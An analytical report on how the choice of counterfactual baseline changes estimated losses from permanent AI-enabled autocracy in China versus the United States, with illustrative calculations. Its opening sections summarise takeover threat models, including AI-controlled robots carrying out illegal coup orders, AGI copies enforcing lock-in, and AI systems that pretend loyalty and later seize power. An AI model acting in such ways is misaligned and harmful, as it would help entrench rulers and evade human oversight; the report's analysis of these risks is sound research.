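# How the choice of counterfactual baseline changes the estimated loss from permanent AI autocracy in China and in the United States

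## What is being compared, and why does a baseline matter?

Permanent AI autocracy is rule by one person or a small group that AI makes practically impossible to remove. Past dictatorships have ended through coups, uprisings, defeat in war, reform, or the deaths of their rulers. Several researchers think advanced AI could prevent most of these endings, so that a government that controlled it at the right moment could stay in power indefinitely. Entrenchment is the event that makes a government's rule permanent in this way.

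Whether permanent AI autocracy would destroy more in the United States or in China depends on an easily missed assumption about what each country would otherwise have become. The United States seems to have more to lose, because it holds competitive elections while a single party already rules China. That may well be right. But the American loss is smaller than it seems if democracy there was going to fail anyway, and if China was going to democratise in a few decades, its loss includes a democracy that no Chinese citizen has yet had. No published work seems to make this comparison from end to end, though plenty bears on its parts.

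### How AI could make rule permanent

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out that even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself. A dictator has to keep enough of the people who do these jobs on his side, because they could replace him with someone who serves them better. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than top human experts would remove this constraint, because a leader could replace soldiers, officials and eventually his closest allies with systems that obey only him.

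Davidson and colleagues describe how an AI-enabled seizure of power might start in a country with working laws. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising, and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders, including ones that make a coup possible. Davidson and colleagues think that people could use advanced AI to seize power over a democracy or an autocracy, and they give the same account of the risk for both.

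80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that once a ruler is in place, strikes and uprisings fail if machines do the work and the fighting, because the population has no labour to withhold and no force to match the state's. Surveillance also makes strikes and uprisings harder to organise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that such authoritarian practices also occur outside authoritarian states. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to let governments search vast amounts of data for dissenters, perhaps with the help of accurate lie detection.

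The remaining obstacle to permanent rule is death, which no dictator has escaped so far. "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest treatment of this problem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.) MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a ruler wants to fix a constitution forever. He first trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. He then gives that AGI power over the police and the army, and the power to stop anyone from building machines with other goals. He stores copies of it in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it. Later systems will learn and change, and might drift from their original purpose, so the regime periodically reloads the first version to check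 them. MacAskill compares this last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the matter to the Supreme Court.

The "constitution" could equally be one man's wishes. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could train a close imitation of his own personality and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without interference from abroad.

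A ruler would not need all of this on the first day. Leaders who can secure their power for ten years can use that time to secure it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before the technology for permanent rule exists, and at the time it might look like only an unusually safe hold on office.

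An autocracy is "permanent" here if its citizens have almost no chance of escaping it, even if escape remains possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that under a stable global totalitarian regime, humanity would lose most of its expected value (the value of each possible future weighted by its probability) even if there were still a very small chance of a successful revolution. The same reasoning applies to a single country.

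### Why such rule might end anyway

The main reason to doubt that an AI autocracy would be permanent is that other countries have their own armies and AI. A ruler can use AI to secure loyalty at home, but not abroad. MacAskill accepts this, and says lock-in inside one country lasts indefinitely only if that country comes to dominate all the others or keeps a stable share of world power. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more sceptical and describes a path with "multiple unlikely steps", starting with dominance over a substantial fraction of the world.

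This argument looks close to decisive for a middling state, but it is much weaker for China and the United States. The same overview counts taking control of a great power as one way to complete the first step, and these two countries are the clearest examples of great powers. Both also have nuclear weapons, which makes outside conquest an unpromising way to end either regime. A rival could still outgrow them, but MacAskill thinks that weaker states could hold what they have even then, if future technology makes territory much easier to defend than to attack.

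A different objection is that AI may not be loyal to the regime that uses it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime can neither frighten autonomous AI agents into compliance nor inspire them to support it. If nobody can make advanced AI reliably loyal, the mechanism fails at its first step. 80,000 Hours adds that would-be dictators who feared this might hesitate to rely on AI at all. But disloyal AI could replace a dictator without returning control of the country to its citizens. Davidson and colleagues consider a coup that succeeds with the help of systems that only pretend to be loyal, and expect that those systems might later take power for themselves.

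Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument in *Weak point in “most important century”*, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "forever" in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, because even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He may be right, but a billion years is long enough for the purposes of this report.

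These doubts concern how likely entrenchment is and how long it would last. The size of the loss is a separate question, and the rest of the comparison assumes that entrenchment happens and lasts.

### Democracy, ordinary autocracy, permanent AI autocracy

This report uses the definition of democracy from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which surveys thousands of scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as an electoral democracy when it holds free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, when the winners actually govern, and when parties, media and civil society can operate on reasonably equal terms. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects civil liberties equally.

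An ordinary autocracy fails the electoral test. It may be brutal and last for generations, but it depends on human soldiers and officials, and it can split, reform or collapse. A permanent AI autocracy cannot end, but it is not crueller by definition. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that rulers who were certain of staying in power would have less reason to silence critics or torture dissidents, although it does not find this very reassuring.

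China is easy to classify, since Nord and colleagues list it among the autocracies and among the lowest-scoring countries in the world. The United States is harder, because the indices disagree. V-Dem has just moved it down from liberal to electoral democracy, based on 2025 data. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) reports that Freedom House still rates the country "free" and the Economist Intelligence Unit labels it a "flawed democracy". It also reports that the Polity Project wrote in January 2025 that the United States was no longer a democracy and stood "at the cusp of autocracy". Because three of the four still class the United States as democratic, the comparison starts by treating it as a democracy.

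### A bad state and a large loss

How bad a situation is differs from how much an event has taken away. Suppose a surgeon of 64 and a medical student of 23 each lose the use of a hand in the same accident. Neither will ever operate again, so they end up in the same state as far as surgery goes. Measured against last year's pay, the surgeon has lost a great deal and the student, who earned nothing, has lost nothing. Measured against what each would have earned from then on, the student has lost most of a career, while the surgeon has lost a year or two before retirement. The same injury is therefore a greater loss for the surgeon under the first baseline and for the student under the second.

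That yardstick is the baseline, the state of affairs against which one measures a loss:

*loss = value of the baseline − value after entrenchment*

China may be in the student's position and the United States in the surgeon's, or the comparison may fail for one or both, depending on where each country was heading. The example does show that even if entrenchment would destroy less in China, life under it would not necessarily be more bearable. The two regimes could be equally bad to live under and still cause different losses, because the baselines differ.

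Some notation helps. Let *d* stand for the value of a country's future if it spends that future as a democracy, *a* for its value under ordinary autocracy, and *e* for its value under permanent AI autocracy. Assume for now that *d* is greater than *a* and *a* greater than *e*. If each country would otherwise have kept its present form of government for ever, the losses are:

- United States: *d* − *e*, which equals (*d* − *a*) + (*a* − *e*)
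- China: *a* − *e*

Permanent AI autocracy would therefore change two things in the United States. It would end democracy, a loss of *d* − *a*, and make the autocracy that replaces it permanent, a further loss of *a* − *e*. China is already an autocracy, so only the second loss applies there. At first sight, then, the American loss is larger by *d* − *a*, the value of having a democracy instead of an ordinary autocracy.

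The two countries count equally here, with the same *d*, *a* and *e* for each, unless a different weighting is stated. This is a substantial simplification. China has about four times as many people as the United States, and a regime that entrenched itself in the country with the best AI might have power far beyond its borders. Davidson and colleagues name the United States as the current leader and China as a possible later one, and they think a coup in the leading country could end in effective control over the rest of the world. Either population or power abroad could easily matter more than the choice of baseline, which is a reason to examine the baseline by itself first.

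Permanence is bad largely because of what it rules out. The term that the two countries share, *a* − *e*, omits most of that loss because *a* describes a future that stays autocratic to the end. If China would have stayed autocratic anyway, it would lose only to the extent that AI rule is worse to live under than ordinary autocracy. But if it would have democratised, it would also lose that democracy, which *a* − *e* does not include. The American estimate has the opposite problem, because *d* assumes that democracy in the United States never fails.

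## Against what can the loss be measured?

Both of these estimates assume that a country would have kept its present form of government forever. Under this frozen-regime baseline, the loss is how much worse the country becomes than it is today. People use something like it whenever they compare before and after. It is convenient because nobody has to forecast what the country would otherwise have become. An index such as V-Dem's describes the country today, so analysts have to imagine only what it would be like under AI autocracy.

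Using a snapshot as the baseline assumes away much of what is in dispute, and the estimated loss depends on the snapshot's date. Because V-Dem recently downgraded the United States, a snapshot taken now gives a smaller loss than one taken a few years ago. A leader who spent ten years dismantling the courts and the press, and only then made his rule permanent, would seem to have destroyed much less than a leader who did all of it in a week.

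### Where the country was heading

The expected-path baseline replaces the snapshot with a forecast. It is the value of the future that the country would have without entrenchment, averaged over the ways that future might go and weighted by their probability. Let *p* be the share of its future that the country would spend as a democracy, averaged in the same way. If nothing else affects the value of that future, then:

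- baseline = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*
- loss = *p* × (*d* − *a*) + (*a* − *e*)

A country that was certain to stay democratic has a *p* of 1, and one that was certain to stay autocratic has a *p* of 0. These two cases reproduce the frozen-regime losses for the United States and China, respectively. The weakness of this baseline is that real countries lie somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. Estimating *p* requires a political forecast that covers centuries, and such forecasts are poor even over decades.

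The closest philosophical counterpart to this baseline comes from work on existential catastrophes, events that would ruin humanity's long-term future. To help define the term, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) begins with an imagined totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make escape impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came when the regime took over, whereas a definition limited to extinction would count the eruption as the catastrophe.

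Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, had already defined it in a way that gives this answer. His definition in *Existential Risks* (2002) covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth and outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The definition is harder to apply to a second example, in which the regime takes over but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If humanity does escape, it seems odd to say that the takeover permanently destroyed its potential. Yet people would have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as the inescapable one, so it seems wrong to exclude it.

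Cotton-Barratt and Ord respond that potential can shrink without vanishing. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever people care about and want in the world. An escape would then be a gain that balances the earlier catastrophe, and they call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe". Under their definition, the slight-chance story can also contain two catastrophes. Humanity loses most of the expected value of its future when it enters the regime, and most of what remains if the chance of escape later disappears.

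China today looks like a country that has gone through the first of those events but not the second. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and permanent AI autocracy would remove the chance of its rule ever ending. The United States would go through both events at once, becoming an autocracy and losing the chance of leaving it. This supports the first impression that the American loss is larger, but only if China's chance of escape was slight, so that it had little left to lose. If China had a good chance of becoming a lasting democracy, the second event could easily do more damage than the first.

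*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) has a small model in which the loss from ruling out a good future depends on how likely that future was. If a future far better than the alternatives has a probability close to neither 0 nor 1, reaching it would be a eucatastrophe and losing the chance of it would be a catastrophe. If that future was almost certain, losing it is still a catastrophe, but reaching it is only slightly better than what was already expected. If it was almost impossible, ruling it out changes very little. American democracy has usually seemed nearly certain. The size of China's loss depends greatly on whether Chinese democracy is moderately likely or almost impossible.

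The analogy is imperfect, because the regime in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example rules the whole world. A Chinese or American regime would leave other countries outside its control, with their own armies and room for exiles. Bostrom classed the permanent enslavement of a people as a "local terminal risk" and reserved "existential" for dangers to humankind as a whole. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition therefore applies to a single country only if that country's future takes the place of humanity's, and whether that is the right future to count is a separate question.

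### Value lost in fact and value lost in expectation

The loss from entrenchment could instead be measured by what it actually destroys, rather than by expected loss. Greaves considers a definition of this kind, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She thinks the definition is reasonable, but it has some strange results. If an AI-enabled dictatorship took over the world and seemed certain to last, nobody could yet know whether the takeover had been an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still turn out to be short-lived. Helping someone across the road would also count as an existential catastrophe if it slightly changed who was born later and this led to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century afterwards.

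A single country poses a worse problem, because the comparison requires a history that never happened. If the Communist Party made its rule permanent in 2035, no one could ever find out whether China would otherwise have become a democracy by 2070. The loss would be large if it would have, and much smaller if not. Expected value avoids this problem because it is based on what people had reason to believe about China's prospects.

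The estimated loss also depends on which probabilities are used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers evidential ones, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. She also takes seriously the chances in ordinary descriptions of politics, such as John F. Kennedy's estimate that the risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. She hesitates over these mainly because it is hard to say which level of description should supply them. On her preferred view, two careful observers with different evidence about the Party's stability could assign different losses to the same event without either being mistaken. This makes it difficult to settle on a single figure, but it seems to accurately reflect how little outsiders know.

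### A loss that people already expected

Greaves turns the definition into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*EV* − *EV*(*C*) > α × [*EV* − *EV*(*X*)]

Here *EV* is the expected value of the future on present evidence, *EV*(*C*) is its expected value if *C* happens, and *EV*(*X*) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the loss from *C*, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. α is the fraction of the loss from extinction that the loss from *C* must reach to count as existential. Greaves suggests 90% for α but would also accept 50%.

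The loss can be expressed as a proportion by dividing it by the value of the baseline, with extinction counted as zero. A regime worse than extinction would then mean a loss of more than 100%. Proportions can also rank two countries differently from absolute amounts, because the same absolute loss is a larger share of a less valuable baseline. A country with bad prospects might lose less than another in absolute terms but still lose nearly all of its baseline value.

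The first term, *EV*, hides a choice. It is the expected future as judged before the event, and it includes the chance that the event will happen. This is the prior-expectation baseline, and it differs from the expected path. Write *B* for the value of the expected path and *q* for the chance of entrenchment. The prior expectation is then *q* × *e* + (1 − *q*) × *B*, and when entrenchment comes, the loss is:

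(1 − *q*) × (*B* − *e*)

The prior-expectation baseline measures how much worse things turned out than people had reason to expect, so the more likely entrenchment was, the smaller the estimated loss. This baseline is sensible for measuring a shock, or for deciding whether an event deserves the word "catastrophe". It would be a misleading guide to which country needs protecting, because the estimated loss would be smallest for the country in the greatest danger.

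Someone who wants to prevent entrenchment should use *B* instead. Lowering the chance of entrenchment by one percentage point raises the expected value of a country's future by a hundredth of *B* − *e*, however likely entrenchment was to begin with, so the factor (1 − *q*) is irrelevant to that decision. This assumes that the preventive measure does not change *B* itself, which a heavy-handed one might. The expected path therefore seems the better of the two baselines for comparing what is at stake in China and in the United States.

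The prior-expectation baseline fails when *q* reaches 1. Greaves imagines that a permanent totalitarian lock-in happened in 2010 and that everyone has known about it since. Someone who applies the formula in 2023 finds no loss, because the lock-in is already part of the evidence and supposing that it happened changes nothing. She calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". She replies that one should use the probabilities from before the event happened, or from before something settled that it would happen. She compares the problem to a puzzle in Bayesian philosophy of science about how long-known facts can support a new theory. She thinks that puzzle must have some solution, and she expects the same kind of solution to work here.

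Her reply works well for a takeover with a clear date, but entrenchment may not have one. If a ruler can use ten secure years to win twenty more, as MacAskill suggests, the decisive step could come long before anyone recognises it. By the time his rule is visibly permanent, the country's prospects may already be terrible, and a baseline set at that point leaves out most of what he did. Setting the baseline before his preparations began avoids this, but the estimated loss can then include a decline that started for other reasons.

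### Bad news and real damage

"The expected value if *C* happens" can mean two different things, and Greaves separates them with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner core knows that powerful AI has already made the dictatorship permanent. Then people find out, and the question is whether their discovery is an existential catastrophe.

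One way to compute *EV*(*C*) is to condition on *C*, updating as though one had just learned it. Learning of the discovery makes it far more likely that the regime is permanent, so expected value falls sharply and the discovery counts as a catastrophe. Greaves finds this verdict unattractive, since the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over and the discovery only revealed it. She admits, though, that someone could reasonably accept the verdict and that little would go wrong in practice.

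She prefers counterfactual imaging, which estimates what would follow if *C* happened and everything *C* does not cause stayed the same. Each way the world might be has its own probability. Imaging moves the probability of each world without the discovery to a world where people make the discovery but the regime is as permanent, or as fragile, as before. In some of these worlds, the regime is fragile and the evidence that it is permanent is misleading. The total probability of a permanent regime does not change, so the discovery does no damage.

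China would suffer Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second catastrophe when AI closed off the chance of escaping autocracy, even if Chinese citizens learned of this only thirty years later. Their despair would be terrible in its own right, but the democratic future would already have been lost.

It also affects the expected path, in a way that Greaves does not discuss. A successful entrenchment is evidence about the country in which it happens. If an American president made his rule permanent, that would suggest that Congress and the courts were already weak. The average American future without entrenchment includes many futures in which those institutions were strong all along. Using that average as the baseline would therefore attribute to the president harm from weaknesses he may only have exploited. A causal estimate compares his rule with what the same United States, with its weak Congress and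 courts, would have become if the attempt had failed. That country's prospects would be worse than the average, so the estimated loss would be smaller.

The same correction applies to China. A party that entrenched itself with AI was probably well organised and in firm control, so it might have kept power for a long time without AI. Its success is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of how democratic China would otherwise have become. The method does not show which country's estimated loss shrinks more.

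### The best future within reach

The expected-path baseline can seem to favor bad governments. If China was unlikely ever to become democratic, this baseline yields a relatively small loss for its citizens, even though their prospects were poor partly because the Party suppressed anyone who tried to improve them. The best-achievable baseline removes this advantage by measuring how far entrenchment leaves a country below the best future it could realistically have reached.

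Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's appeal to "potential" as comparing humanity with "the most optimistic potential we could reach", so that failing to gain something very good is itself a catastrophe. They think people more naturally describe losses as events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it sounds strained to call billions of years in which nothing happened a catastrophe.

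The best achievable future is a good baseline for describing how much a country could gain, but it exaggerates how much a particular event destroys, especially where prospects were already poor. Suppose China could have become a lasting democracy but would in fact have remained an ordinary autocracy for ever, with no help from AI. Measured against its best achievable future, it would have suffered an enormous loss even though no takeover or other event caused it. If AI made the autocracy permanent, using this baseline would attribute the whole loss to AI, including the part that would have happened anyway.

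Greaves doubts that humanity's potential should be defined as its best possible future. In one of her cases, a global dictatorship takes over and will very likely last until humanity goes extinct, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so this definition implies that humanity has lost no potential, which is hard to believe. One could instead compare the best future before the takeover with the average future after it, but this mixes an optimistic standard with a realistic one.

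Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. She objects that people fear a permanent dictatorship largely because they do not expect humanity to act so well, so assuming perfect conduct excludes the cases the definition should cover. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value. If she is right, Bostrom's definition does not need a best-achievable baseline, and he disagrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord less than it seems.

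### A minimum owed to everyone

All the baselines so far depend on what a country had or might have had. A fixed-standard baseline instead measures how far life after entrenchment falls below a minimum of freedom or welfare that everyone is owed. Poverty lines work the same way, and so does *Burden of disease attributable to unsafe drinking water, sanitation, and hygiene*, which compares people's actual exposure with levels based as closely as possible on the indicators for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

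A fixed minimum standard is appealing because a history of mistreatment does not lower it. A person in Chengdu has the same claim as a person in Chicago not to disappear into a secret prison, and if the two AI regimes were equally bad, both people would be equally far below the minimum. But this measures a shortfall, not a loss, and much of the Chinese shortfall already exists without AI entrenchment. The standard also excludes losses above the minimum. If the minimum were low enough, the United States could go from a flourishing democracy to a tolerable but permanent autocracy without any measured loss.

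### The same choice in public health

Epidemiologists faced this problem when they began to estimate how much of the world's illness comes from smoking, dirty water or high blood pressure. They could estimate how much disease smoking causes only by comparing actual smoking with some other level of smoking. In a 1999 paper on the Global Burden of Disease studies, which compare causes of death and disability worldwide, Murray and López called the choice of this alternative "the critical step".

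They distinguished four alternatives, which *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding* (Ogbo, Page and colleagues, 2018) describes. The theoretical minimum is the exposure that would produce the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could achieve it. The plausible minimum is one that people can imagine reaching. The feasible minimum is one that some population has already reached, and the cost-effective minimum is what affordable measures could deliver. For tobacco, the theoretical minimum is a population in which everyone is a lifelong non-smoker, according to Lopez in *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework*.

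Murray and López recommended the plausible minimum, but Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016) report in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* that every round of the studies up to theirs had used the theoretical minimum. Measuring against a single ideal makes very different risks and countries comparable, which matters a great deal in a worldwide study, but it also produces large numbers that no health minister could act on.

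All four alternatives are versions of the best-achievable baseline that define "achievable" more or less strictly. None forecasts what a population will do if left alone. They are still useful here because "the best future that China could realistically reach" is as vague as "the least smoking that a country could realistically reach". *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries* makes the idea more precise by using, for each age and sex, the best level observed in any of the eleven countries. It rejects a smoke-free ideal partly because policy can turn smokers into former smokers but not into people who never smoked. Similarly, China could become a new democracy but not an old one, so a realistic best case would have to allow for whatever weaknesses new democracies have.

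The choice of baseline can change a ranking as well as a total. Most Nigerian infants are not exclusively breastfed, and Ogbo and colleagues estimated how much several conditions contribute to this. Four of the conditions (little or no maternal education, few or no antenatal visits, birth at home, and birth without a health professional) together accounted for 52.8% of cases when the baseline was eliminating them entirely, but 10.5% when it was improvements that looked feasible.

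The four conditions also changed order when considered one at a time. Poor maternal education ranked first when measured against elimination, at 22.8%, and last when measured against feasible change, at 0.5%. Too few antenatal visits rose from last, at 9.7% against elimination, to first, at 5.4% against feasible change. The feasible estimates are very uncertain, and their ranges all include zero, so the new order is not a firm finding about Nigeria. The order changed because Ogbo and colleagues assumed that realistic programmes could cut the share of women with no antenatal care from 22% to 5%, but the share with the least schooling only from 23% to 22%.

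## How does the baseline change the ranking?

The ranking of two countries can depend on the baseline, just as the ranking of four health risks can. The following example uses illustrative values, not estimates. A country's future is worth 100 as a democracy (*d*), 40 under ordinary autocracy (*a*) and 20 under permanent AI autocracy (*e*), and the two countries count equally.

These values can be interpreted as gambles. *No easy eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) counts a superb future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of the superb one and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain. For a single country, with extinction at zero, *a* = 40 means that ordinary autocracy for certain is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of lasting democracy and a 60% chance that everyone in the country dies. That is a very bleak view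 of ordinary autocracy, and many people who live under one would presumably refuse the gamble. The example uses such a low value to make the differences easy to see.

*e* also leaves out any small chance of escape, but including a 1% chance of escaping straight into lasting democracy would raise it only from 20 to 20.8.

### The losses side by side

If each country would otherwise have kept its current form of government forever, the United States loses 100 − 20 = 80, four times China's loss of 40 − 20 = 20.

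Now suppose that without entrenchment the United States would be a democracy for 70% of its future (*p* = 0.7) and China for 30% (*p* = 0.3). The American future is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, and the Chinese future 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. The losses are 62 for the United States and 38 for China. The United States still loses more, but only about 1.6 times as much.

The table adds the other baselines. In the prior-expectation row, people are assumed to have put the chance of entrenchment at 10% in the United States and 50% in China. The fixed-standard row uses an assumed minimum of 50, and the "loss" there is the shortfall from that minimum. The percentages give each loss as a share of its own baseline.

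| Baseline | Value of baseline, US | Value of baseline, China | Loss, US | Loss, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen regime | 100 | 40 | 80 (80%) | 20 (50%) |
| Expected path | 82 | 58 | 62 (76%) | 38 (66%) |
| Prior expectation | 75.8 | 39 | 55.8 (74%) | 19 (49%) |
| Best achievable | 100 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Fixed standard | 50 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |

The tie in the best-achievable row depends on both countries being able to reach the same best future. If a new Chinese democracy could be worth at most 90, China would lose 70 and the United States would again have the larger loss. A more ambitious ideal makes both losses larger. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "best feasible" if it lies at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and he expects humanity, if it survives, to get less than 10% of that value. If the best feasible future were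 worth 1,000 for each country, each would lose 980, whether or not it is a democracy today.

Of China's shortfall of 30 on the fixed standard, 10 would exist under ordinary autocracy anyway, so AI accounts for only 20.

Government economists have chosen a forecast over a frozen baseline in their own work. The US Environmental Protection Agency has to estimate what its rules achieve, and EPA (2017) defines the baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed rule. It notes that present conditions would not necessarily continue in that world, because the economy would change even without regulation, and it tells analysts to allow for expected changes in population, technology and consumer tastes. The agency's more recent guidance, EPA (2024), counts the baseline among the design choices that can have "a profound impact on analytic outcomes".

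Both the expected path and the frozen baseline contain forecasts. The frozen baseline sets *p* at exactly 1 for the United States and exactly 0 for China, which are more extreme predictions than almost anyone would defend. The expected path's figures of 0.7 and 0.3 may be badly wrong, but they allow for change in either country.

### Where the gap comes from

Let each country have its own *p* and its own *e*, and keep *d* and *a* the same for both. Subtracting China's expected-path loss from the American one gives the gap:

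**gap = [*p*(US) − *p*(China)] × (*d* − *a*) + [*e*(China) − *e*(US)]**

The first term is the difference in democratic prospects multiplied by how much better democracy is than ordinary autocracy. In the example, this is 0.4 × 60 = 24, the whole difference between 62 and 38. The frozen baseline gives the widest gap, 60, because its difference in prospects is the largest possible, 1 − 0.

The second term is the difference in value between the two AI regimes, which is zero here because both are worth 20. If permanent rule would be worse in China, *e*(China) is lower, so the term is negative and the gap shrinks.

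If the two AI regimes are equally bad, which country loses more depends only on *p*. People who think democracy is better than autocracy, but disagree about how much better, will disagree about the size of the gap between the two losses. They can disagree about which country loses more only if they also disagree about how the countries would have developed without AI autocracy.

Raising *a*, the value of ordinary autocracy, from 40 to 70 while holding everything else fixed increases the losses to 71 and 59, because AI rule now replaces something better in the years when either country would have been an ordinary autocracy. But the gap falls from 24 to 12, because democracy's advantage over ordinary autocracy has halved. So someone who thinks life under today's Chinese government is fairly good should expect permanent AI rule to cause a larger loss in both countries, with a smaller gap between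 them.

The formula needs another term if democracy is worth more in one country than in the other. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) has a similar decomposition, for a different purpose. It splits the effect of an action on the long-term future into two parts, one from changing the chance of an existential catastrophe and one from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. In its notation, the effect is

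(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

where *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the value of the future in that case, *x* is the action and *b* is the baseline of doing nothing useful. The improvement in *K* counts only in futures that avoid catastrophe, so *Pₓ* multiplies it.

The same is true of democracy. If an American democracy were worth 110 and a Chinese one still 100, the American loss would rise by 0.7 × 10 = 7. If instead the Chinese democracy were worth 110 and the American one 100, China's loss would rise by only 0.3 × 10 = 3, because China is less likely to be a democracy.

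### Losing democracy and losing the way back

Suppose permanent AI autocracy is no crueller than ordinary autocracy, with the same prisons and censorship, and differs only in that nobody can ever remove it, so *e* = *a* = 40. On the frozen baseline, the United States loses 60 and China loses nothing.

The frozen baseline gives China no loss from permanent AI autocracy, because it already assumes that the Communist Party would rule forever. This is hard to accept, since China is the one of the two countries that already has the kind of government AI would make permanent. On the expected path, the loss is 42 for the United States and 18 for China, where it represents the value of the democratic years the country might have had.

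The frozen baseline gives an even stranger result if rulers who feel safe become a little milder, a possibility that 80,000 Hours raised. With *e* at 45, it implies that China would gain 5 from losing every future chance to change its government, while the expected path still gives a loss of 13. Milder rule is better for people in the years when China would have been an autocracy anyway, but the frozen baseline leaves out the years when China would not have been one.

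Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat entering a totalitarian regime and losing the hope of escape as separate catastrophes, and the example gives a loss for each if *e* is again 20 and the American entrenchment happens in stages. The United States first becomes an ordinary autocracy with China's prospects of democracy, *p* = 0.3, and the value of its future falls from 82 to 58, a loss of 24. AI then makes the regime permanent, and the value falls to 20, a further loss of 38.

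China is already an autocracy, so it loses only the 38 that permanence adds. The gap of 24 between the countries comes from the United States becoming an ordinary autocracy, which could happen without AI. Permanence itself adds the same loss in both countries.

The ranking depends on how likely a fallen American democracy would be to recover. If *p* dropped to 0.05 after the American fall, the United States would lose 39 from becoming an autocracy and 23 from the autocracy becoming permanent. If Americans who remembered free elections had a good chance of restoring them, with *p* at 0.5, the United States would lose 12 from the fall and 50 from permanence. The total is 62 in both cases. In the second case, the loss from permanence would be larger for the United States than for China, even though both were already autocracies.

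### Why an expected disaster looks small

On the prior-expectation baseline, the loss is the expected-path loss multiplied by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance people gave entrenchment beforehand. For the United States, with *q* = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 62 = 55.8. For China, with *q* = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 38 = 19. China's loss is halved only because people already gave entrenchment a 50% chance; the regime is as bad as before, and the future it replaced was as good.

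Swapping the two chances of entrenchment reverses the ranking. If observers had put the chance at 50% in the United States and 10% in China, the losses would be 31 for the United States and 34.2 for China. Both pairs of chances are invented, and it is not obvious that the Chinese one should be higher. Forethought warns that AI-enabled coups could happen even in established democracies, and *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the American president and the Chinese general secretary could most easily seize permanent power with AI. If the chances were equal, both losses would shrink by the same factor and their ratio would stay at 1.6.

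The prior chance can determine whether an event counts as a catastrophe. Greaves would accept a threshold of half the value of the future, with extinction as the benchmark. If that threshold is applied to a single country, Chinese entrenchment meets it on the expected path, where the loss is 66% of the baseline, but narrowly misses it on the prior expectation, where the loss is 49%. American entrenchment meets the threshold on both baselines.

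Event studies in finance have the same problem. They estimate what a piece of news is worth to companies from how far their share prices move when it arrives. But prices already reflect what investors expect, so the method captures the full value of the news only when it is a complete surprise, and otherwise gives a lower bound (Langer and Lemoine 2020, *Estimating Event Probabilities*).

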